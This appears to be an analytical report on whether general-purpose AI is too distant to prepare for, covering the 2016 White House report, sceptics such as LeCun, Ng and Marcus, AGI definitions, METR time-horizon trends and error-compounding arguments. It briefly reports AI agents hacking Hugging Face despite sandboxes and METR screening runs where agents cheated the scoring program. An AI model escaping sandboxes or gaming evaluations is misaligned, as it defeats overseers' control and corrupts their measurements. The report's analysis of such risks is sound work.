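# The argument that general-purpose AI is too distant to analyse, and what uncertain forecasts mean for guardrails

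## The argument and its four claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers and officials have long disagreed about whether to prepare for it before anyone knows how to build it. Opponents of early preparation tend to argue that current AI is far from that level, that nobody can tell how a later system would work, and that safety research and regulation aimed at such systems are therefore premature. The dispute revived in September 2026 after people in the AI industry issued new warnings about loss of human control, as PBS News reported in *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026).

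The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy for the White House, made almost all of the sceptical argument ten years earlier in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Council defined "General AI" as a notional system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It saw a "broad chasm" between that and the narrow AI of the day, which played strategy games, translated text or recognised images. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was "at least decades" away. In the covering letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith, two White House science and technology officials, called human-level machines "very unlikely" in the next 20 years.

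The Council then argued that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not those concerns were justified. It said agencies should deal with the security, privacy and safety risks already apparent, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. According to the Council, the people and organisations that had sent in comments generally agreed that broad rules for AI research or practice would be inadvisable for the time being.

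The evidence for the date was less settled than the wording suggested. In a footnote, the Council said expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. Elsewhere it cited a survey in which half the AI researchers thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. That figure is hard to reconcile with the covering letter. If human-level machines were very unlikely by 2036 but about as likely as not by 2040, nearly all of the 50 percent chance would have to fall in the four years between. The Council did call the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and it had some reason to distrust enthusiasts. Herb Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

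But the main strength of the Council's position is that it hardly depends on when general-purpose AI arrives. If officials would choose the same policies either way, they need not settle who is right about superintelligence. This position easily becomes the stronger one that long-term risks can be ignored. Bundy (2017), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, accepted the Council's position and praised the Council for ignoring the "Singularity", the idea that machine intelligence will run away from human control. The Council had in fact asked for research on long-term risks, a recommendation Bundy passed over.

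### The systems in dispute

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on the result, and adjustable numbers called parameters set how much each input counts. Engineers give a training program many examples and a way of scoring the output, and the program adjusts the parameters until the score improves, so the engineers do not write the network's rules by hand. Anyone with access can read every number in the trained network and still be unable to explain why it works, a difficulty the Council had already noted in 2016.

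A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns by predicting text, usually with further training to make it follow instructions and carry out tasks. An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Usually, a program gives an LLM a goal and some tools, such as a web browser. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends. General-purpose autonomy would be the ability to work this way on long, unfamiliar tasks in many fields with little human direction.

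A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI capability will arrive, such as "at least decades". A guardrail is any technical safeguard, company policy or law meant to keep an AI system within safe limits. The term covers both sandboxes (isolated computing environments in which an agent can do no outside damage) and diplomacy. For example, in October 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China, according to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*.

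### Four claims and the steps between them

The sceptical argument contains four separate claims.

1. The distance claim: current AI methods are far from general-purpose autonomy.
2. The character claim: nobody can usefully predict today how future general-purpose systems will work and behave.
3. The waiting claim: safety work on such systems is mostly wasted until a design for them exists.
4. The guardrail claim: present rules and safeguards should address present systems and not imagined later ones.

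The Council asserted the distance claim and, in substance, the guardrail claim. It did not accept the waiting claim, since it recommended long-term research. It addressed the character claim briefly, saying that leading researchers saw no clear path to general AI and that explosive growth in machine intelligence was far from certain.

The distance claim does not entail the character claim, because some distant events are predictable. Astronomers can describe an eclipse a century away. The argument needs the further premise that general-purpose systems will come from methods so unlike today's that little learned now carries over. That may be true, but a long timeline is weak evidence for it. Near events can also be unpredictable, as next month's share prices are. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) called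 the social effects of AI three to five years out "anyone's guess", even if capabilities stay as they are, though they thought technical progress was easier to predict.

The character claim does lend the waiting claim some support, since work on making a system safe has no clear object if nobody can say how the system will behave. Even so, the advice to wait needs a further premise about how long preparation takes. Suppose that a workable design becomes known at date D, that a system built on it could first do serious harm at date T, and that making it safe takes L years. Waiting for the design is safe only if

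L ≤ T − D.

The distance claim is about the time between now and T, and it does not establish how long the time between D and T will be. If T is forty years away, but the design becomes clear only two years before T and the safety work takes five years, people who wait for the design before starting that work will finish it three years after T.

The argument also assumes that people would notice general AI approaching in time to respond. Barack Obama said as much in a 2016 interview with *Wired*: if signs of general intelligence emerged over three decades or five, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, includes an extract from the interview. The Council's plan to watch for milestones depends on the same assumption,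 though the Council conceded that growing secrecy in commercial laboratories could make progress harder to monitor.

Some respondents to the government's call for comments still wanted research to start early. Andrew Critch of MIRI asked for a theory that would let people reason about a superintelligent machine before anyone ran one, even in testing. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wanted public funding for research on systems that learn what their users want, so that the field would not be reacting after serious problems had occurred. Neither request depended on a short timeline; Goodfellow was writing about "the very long term".

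Early work may also be useless even though the time between design and danger is too short to do the work then. Waiting does not help in that case either. Developers would have to slow down once the design appeared, and somebody would need the authority to make them. Under the guardrail claim, rules granting that authority would be postponed.

The guardrail claim follows from distance only if legislators can write good rules faster than the systems arrive, so the problem of preparation time applies to parliaments as well as laboratories. The character claim is a better reason, because a rule written for an imagined design may not fit the real one. The Council relied instead on its same-policies argument, which holds that today's policies would also suit a world with dangerous general AI. An official can't know this without knowing something about what such an AI would require, so anyone who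 accepts the character claim in full has to give up the same-policies argument.

### Three arguments that resemble it

Some sceptics think that AGI may be impossible. Sven Koenig, answering the 2016 call for comments on behalf of a professional society's AI group, wrote that superintelligence was decades away and "might never be realized". Safety work on AGI is pointless if AGI can never exist, but at worst early if AGI is merely distant. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs the startup AMI Labs, clearly believes that it is distant rather than impossible. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were "on a good path" to human-level intelligence.

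The view that advanced AI would be harmless is another separate claim. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce told the government in 2016 that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". If true, that would hold even for an AGI built next year. LeCun has made a related argument about recent incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did what people had asked of them and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". That may be so, but the agents were, by LeCun's own account, far from human-level intelligence and still broke into another company, so distance from AGI is poor evidence of safety. LeCun had himself said at Brown that agents might be dangerous if they cannot predict the results of their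 actions.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capable AI will spread slowly. They treat inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products as separate stages. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but this use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit, so it does not depend on the claim that general-purpose AI is distant. But it assumes that risks arise when people deploy AI and not while they develop it. The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for that assumption, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in sandboxes at the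 time.

### Who holds which claims

In 2016, the argument that general-purpose AI was far off was that each narrow task needed its own methods. A single LLM now translates, writes software and answers legal questions, so current sceptics have had to find other reasons, and they disagree about what follows from them. Besides LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known sceptics are Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University.

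| | Distance | Character | Waiting | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Yes, for LLMs | No | Largely | Yes |
| Ng | Yes | Not consistently | Largely | Yes |
| Marcus | Yes, for LLMs | No clear position | No | Wants stricter rules now |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not needed | Yes, beyond a certain horizon | In part | Yes |

LeCun considers LLMs a dead end because they learn from text and cannot foresee what an action will do in the physical world. He proposes instead a "world model", which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". This is a confident view of what future AI will be like, and it is in tension with his well-known comparison of today's safety worries to planning in 1925 for transatlantic jets. He has a design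 in mind, and AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to develop it, so there is already something to examine.

PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reports that Ng expects AGI, meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, to take decades. He once likened fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports his charge that the industry stokes such warnings for publicity and to shape regulation. In 2023 Ng told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. Giving so low an estimate seems to require claiming to know a good deal about systems that do not exist yet.

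Marcus agrees that general-purpose AI is distant but draws nearly the opposite policy conclusion. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who announce AGI mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world. Marcus does expect AGI by some other route, and Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) also reports his complaint that "you can't really align" LLMs, meaning that you can't make them reliably do what people intend. On that view, the shortcomings of LLMs are a reason for tighter control. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called for a public boycott because he thinks the leading laboratories have no serious plan for the risks, though he said he was not very worried about extinction.

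Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the character claim. They write "We do not know" about the world that follows the advanced AI they describe, and they compare trying to foresee it to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They see no need to plan that far ahead. They accept the waiting claim only for that distant period, because they value technical safety research on nearer systems and credit it with many ideas for keeping people in control. They oppose drastic intervention premised on superintelligence. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, pointed out that this objection does not apply to laws against the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

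## General-purpose autonomy: definitions and how near systems are

The claim that general-purpose AI is distant combines two separate properties, generality and autonomy. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, including tasks unlike those in its training. Autonomy is how much of a task it can do without a person choosing the steps, catching the mistakes or deciding when the work is good enough. A chess program that plays a whole game unaided has plenty of autonomy but can't do anything else. A chatbot that answers questions about tax, cooking and Roman history is fairly general but may still need a person to decide what happens after each answer.

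A system that proves new theorems but cannot tidy a kitchen is harder to classify. It may only lack hands, in which case the failure is little evidence about its intelligence, since a paralysed mathematician could not tidy the kitchen either. One way to find out is to let the system direct a person through a camera and a headset. If it can work out where the pans go in an unfamiliar house, and has the person move a knife away from a toddler, its limitation is physical and it needs a better robot. If it can't, it lacks some of the generality that nearly every adult has, however good its mathematics.

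Some systems combine high autonomy with low generality. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. However, Axiom's staff directed the work, and a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow. An agent that can always check whether it is right can work for much longer than one that has to judge for itself. Waymo's driverless taxis also carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they do only that job, in areas the company has approved.

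### Three definitions of AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that match or beat people at "most economically valuable work" in many different fields. The phrase comes from OpenAI's charter, which also requires the systems to be "highly autonomous". Sarma and colleagues instead emphasise measurable task performance, and accept that a system could therefore qualify as AGI without pursuing goals of its own. They also concede that "most" is ambiguous. Counting by wages, hours or number of occupations could give three different dates for the arrival of AGI, and on any of these counts a good part of the work is physical.

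Expert surveys usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which Sarma and colleagues define in two ways. Their summary describes machines that outperform people at every task, while their chapter on definitions describes systems that would do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. A machine that was worse than people at a single craft would fail the first definition, but it could be worse at nearly half of all professions and still meet the second. The wording also affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey, researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence.

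Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The definition does not require physical skill. *'It's Soon'*, a 2026 article in The Free Press Journal, reports that he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed four years later. Almost no human would pass this test, and a system that did most paid work competently but never had a deep new idea would fail it. Sarma and colleagues describe an attempt by Dan Hendrycks and others to measure similar abilities, using tests adapted from psychology in ten areas such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, a model from August 2025, scored 57 percent, with severe deficits in long-term memory.

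The claim that AGI is far away can be modest or very strong, depending on how AGI is defined. If AGI must be able to do every task, the claim is easy to defend, because a single task that AI keeps failing at is enough. If AGI only has to do most economically valuable work, a sceptic has to show that AI will keep failing at a large share of paid work.

### Whether AGI is a threshold at all

LeCun went further in July 2026 and dismissed the G in AGI as nonsense. He has long held that human intelligence is itself specialised, with people good at what their bodies and societies have demanded of them and bad at much else. The no-free-lunch theorem is a mathematical result in the same spirit. It shows that no learning method does better than any other when performance is averaged over all logically possible problems.

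Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, disagrees. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Wilson, Goldblum, Finzi and Rowan argued that the theorem has little bearing on practice. Most logically possible problems have no pattern, but the problems people actually meet have structure that a short program could describe. A single learner biased towards simple explanations can therefore do well in seemingly unrelated fields. They also found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated domains.

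Wilson's argument is stronger for the purposes of this report. General-purpose autonomy only requires breadth comparable to a person's, which is a meaningful target even if people are specialised and, as LeCun rightly says, nothing is good at everything. LeCun himself describes "human-level intelligence" as a goal.

*AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that there is no level of capability at which AI's effects on the economy or on safety suddenly arrive. Nothing as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion would mark the arrival of AGI. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan repeated that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he also said that people should take the prospect of self-improving AI seriously. The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 somewhat supports this view. Latent Space, a newsletter for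 AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said AGI was here. It is hard to see how that statement could have helped an employer or a regulator do anything they could not already do with the test scores.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND largely agree that AGI has no single threshold. They call it a family of related concepts and separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, products use it widely, and society changes measurably. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are describing different stages. But Sarma and colleagues are more worried by uneven capability, the mixture of expert performance on some tasks and failure on others that people find easy. The unevenness may never smooth out into general competence, and a system that falls short of every definition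 of AGI could still be dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion. If so, the lack of a threshold does not support the claim that general-purpose AI is too distant to analyse, since there is no definite point from which to measure the distance.

### How METR measures task length

The time horizon is the most widely cited measure of AI agents' progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long a skilled person needs to do them. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes.

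According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR starts the calculation by paying professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, but relies on estimates for some tasks. AI agents then attempt the same tasks six times each, and METR checks for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program.

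METR next fits a curve to each agent's results. If t is the human time for a task, the probability that the agent succeeds is roughly

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where the fit chooses h and β. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With β = 1, for example, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as h.

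The 50 percent success rate is an average over tasks that can differ a lot. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits an exponential trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks, estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

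### Extrapolating the trend

METR again updated its measure of the length of tasks AI can finish on November 20, 2026. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

If the trend continues from September 2026, going from a work week (40 hours) to a work month (167 hours) will take log₂(167/40), or about 2.1, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a little over seven months. A work year (2,000 hours) is about 5.6 doublings from the work week, or about twenty months.

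| Doubling time | Horizon of a work month | Horizon of a work year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (recent trend) | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | November 2027 | End of 2029 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their seven-month doubling trend and expected AI to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Even at the slower rate in the table, AI would reach that point in less than three years.

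The starting figure is uncertain, but this has a limited effect on the forecast dates. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if the true horizon today were 17 hours instead of 40, the dates in the upper row would slip by a little over four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

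The strongest models have also become difficult to measure. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 suite had completion times from human attempts. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, and in May it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks for this reason.

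Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour, so some of the rapid growth between them came from crossing a range where difficulty barely rises. That range ends at 30 minutes, so it can't explain the growth since then from one hour to a work week.

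### What the time horizon leaves out

Most jobs require a success rate well above 50 percent. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with task length measured as the time a human would need. The chance of success then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. On this model, the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of one work week would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate.

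The tasks are also cleaner than most work. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score the result. None involves moving anything in the physical world. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and a person who knows it well is much faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

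So the table above is a forecast about software and similar work that a computer can check. Extending it to general-purpose autonomy requires assuming that skill on these tasks carries over to tasks a computer can't check.

Models' progress may not extend to work whose success is hard to check. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts. This works well when the program can tell at once whether an attempt succeeded, and much less well when success is vague or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covered this kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers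 asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile fully with the finding that no design was useful. Two data points are also too few to establish a trend, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Still, one would not expect a skill that was decades away to improve from clear failure to borderline in a year.

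### Systems in late 2026

AI has quickly moved from failure to near-perfect scores on problems with checkable answers. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

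Sceptics could once reply that such models only do well on material resembling their training data. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small interactive games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent. MindStudio, a software company, points out that OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps and compared the result with older models tested under less favourable conditions. This makes the size of the jump uncertain, but the system does now solve the games. The ARC Prize team, which runs the test, called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it does not prove general intelligence. That caution seems right, as the games are small and digital, but it is no longer tenable to argue that general-purpose AI is distant because current AI cannot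 handle anything new.

Scores on ordinary computer work are lower. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes a task, up from 65.7 percent at 75 minutes for its predecessor. On Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of long, messy work at the command line, MindStudio reports about 57.9 percent for Astra. Astra's performance is also uneven between mathematics and software. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts it at a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics scale but at 164 on its software scale, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

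The results on paid work are more helpful to the sceptics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models that lead its general capability index. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks set by its staff than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to check. A research organisation is hardly typical of the economy, but the failure at Epoch still helps the sceptics' case because the tasks are desk work in a field that AI developers know well, where one would expect models to be strong.

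The evidence on physical work is weaker, since none of these scores comes from a test of it. A model could score 100 percent on all of them and still be unable to direct a robot around an unfamiliar kitchen. Driverless taxis show that machines can operate safely in public for long periods, but they took years of engineering for a single task, so their success is poor evidence that household robots are near.

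Progress in AI research could change the pace of progress everywhere else. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

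Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra guesses that the present figure is about ten, because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

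These numbers are large, but the systems still cannot do the whole job. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. People still choose most of the problems and decide what counts as a good answer. Even so, such systems may be speeding up the arrival of general-purpose autonomy. If they are, a sceptic who extrapolates from the pace of earlier years will overestimate how far away it is.

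### What remains of the distance claim

In 2016, the prevailing version of the argument that general-purpose AI is too distant to analyse was that AI is narrow and each task needs its own methods. That claim is false. Another version, that AI can work only for minutes before it needs help, is also false, at least for work that a computer can check.

The distance claim holds today in a limited form, because no system can yet take over a wide range of jobs and do them reliably without direction. Hong's result and METR's judgement tasks support this. AGI has therefore probably not arrived on RAND's definition, despite what Brockman said. On Hassabis's definition, the gap lies mostly in judgement, memory and original thought. The gap is widest under the "every task" definition, which also covers robots.

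The time-horizon trend gives no support to the claim that this gap will last decades, and on checkable work it points to a few years at most. A sceptic can still argue for decades on the grounds that judgement will not follow from more training on checkable problems, or that competence in the physical world needs something LLMs lack. Both are possible, but they are claims about the limits of current methods. A sceptic has to argue for those limits directly, because today's failures alone do not show which of them will last.

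## Arguments that current methods cannot reach general-purpose autonomy

Several researchers argue directly that current methods are limited, and most of them have built AI systems. The best-known argument, LeCun's, is short enough to fit on one slide.

### Accumulating errors

An LLM is autoregressive: it produces one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text so far, and predicts the next token from the result. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that the model never finds its way back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

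P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.001, the chance that an answer is still correct is about 37 percent at 1,000 tokens and 0.005 percent at 10,000. A better model has a smaller e, but any e above zero makes a long enough answer almost certain to fail. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes LeCun as saying in September 2025: "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." LeCun also noted on the slide that the formula assumes independent errors, and *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that he has called this a strong assumption.

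LLMs show something like this decay on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which leading LLMs usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves). With more disks, their success rate fell to zero.

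Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Dropping only the first does little to change the result. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite evidence that only about 9 percent of tokens depend on distant context, and argue that most of the risk lies in these "key" tokens. But an answer of 10,000 tokens with e = 0.001 contains ten errors on average, and if all ten fall among 900 key tokens, the chance of an answer with no errors is still about 0.004 percent. The decay slows only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it does, and that it may even level off, but they concede that nobody has yet measured both this growth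 and the error rates on the same benchmark. Their assumption seems doubtful for long projects, since running a business for a year takes more decisions than running it for a week.

The assumption that errors are independent matters more, and if it is false, LeCun's problem could be either milder or worse. If errors come in clusters of a hundred, an average of ten errors per run means that about nine runs in ten have none. But a mistake that stays in the model's context can cause further mistakes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which the failure rate at step t is q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the initial rate and c is the influence of earlier errors. With c = 0.01, the rate nearly triples within 100 steps. The paper does not estimate c from data, so this only illustrates how dependence could make the problem worse.

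The argument depends most heavily on the assumption that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a newer version of the argument, makes the same assumption: later tokens never undo a mistake. People who write 10,000 words make plenty of mistakes and go back to fix them. Suppose an agent goes off track with probability e = 0.001 at each step but, once off track, notices and repairs the problem with probability r = 0.05 at each step. In the long run, it is on track with probability

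r / (r + e) = 0.05 / 0.051,

or about 98 percent, and this does not fall as the task gets longer. Miranda proposes testing whether a model with recovery fits real systems better than LeCun's formula, but reports no results.

Meyerson and colleagues did build a system that corrects errors, called MAKER. It splits a task into single steps and gives each step to a fresh LLM call that sees only what the step requires. It samples answers until one has k more votes than any other, and throws out badly formatted answers, because a formatting error is often a sign of faulty reasoning. If each sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

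1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 2, a step fails about once in a million times. A run of 10,000 steps then succeeds 99 percent of the time instead of 0.005 percent, but needs about twice as many calls to the model. Using fairly small models, MAKER solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

This disproves the idea that a system built from LLMs must fail on long tasks, but it does not show that LLMs can do every long task. Meyerson and colleagues started with a task already divided into steps, and in most jobs working out the steps is much of the work. Voting also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, for example because it lacks a fact.

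LeCun could answer that a checker or a voting scheme is the "major redesign" he asked for. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues similarly for a different architecture, in which the system uses feedback from its surroundings to correct its model of them. But an LLM agent that runs its own code and reads the error message also gets feedback. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) concludes that one long run deteriorates exponentially, but that splitting it into segments with resets prevents this. If such changes count as a redesign, developers have already made it, and the argument is weak evidence about how far away general-purpose AI is.

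The growth in task length supports the same conclusion. Under LeCun's formula, an agent that succeeds half the time on a run of a million tokens must have a per-token error rate, e, of about 0.7 in a million. Agents that finish a week's worth of software work must therefore either make extremely few fatal errors or repair most of them. LeCun's argument remains strong where nobody can detect an error in time or undo it, as in surgery, and it may partly explain why agents do worse on work that no program can check.

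### Text and a child's eyesight

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives a recent version of his calculation. The internet has 20 to 30 trillion tokens of publicly available text. At about 3 bytes each, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through sight alone. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

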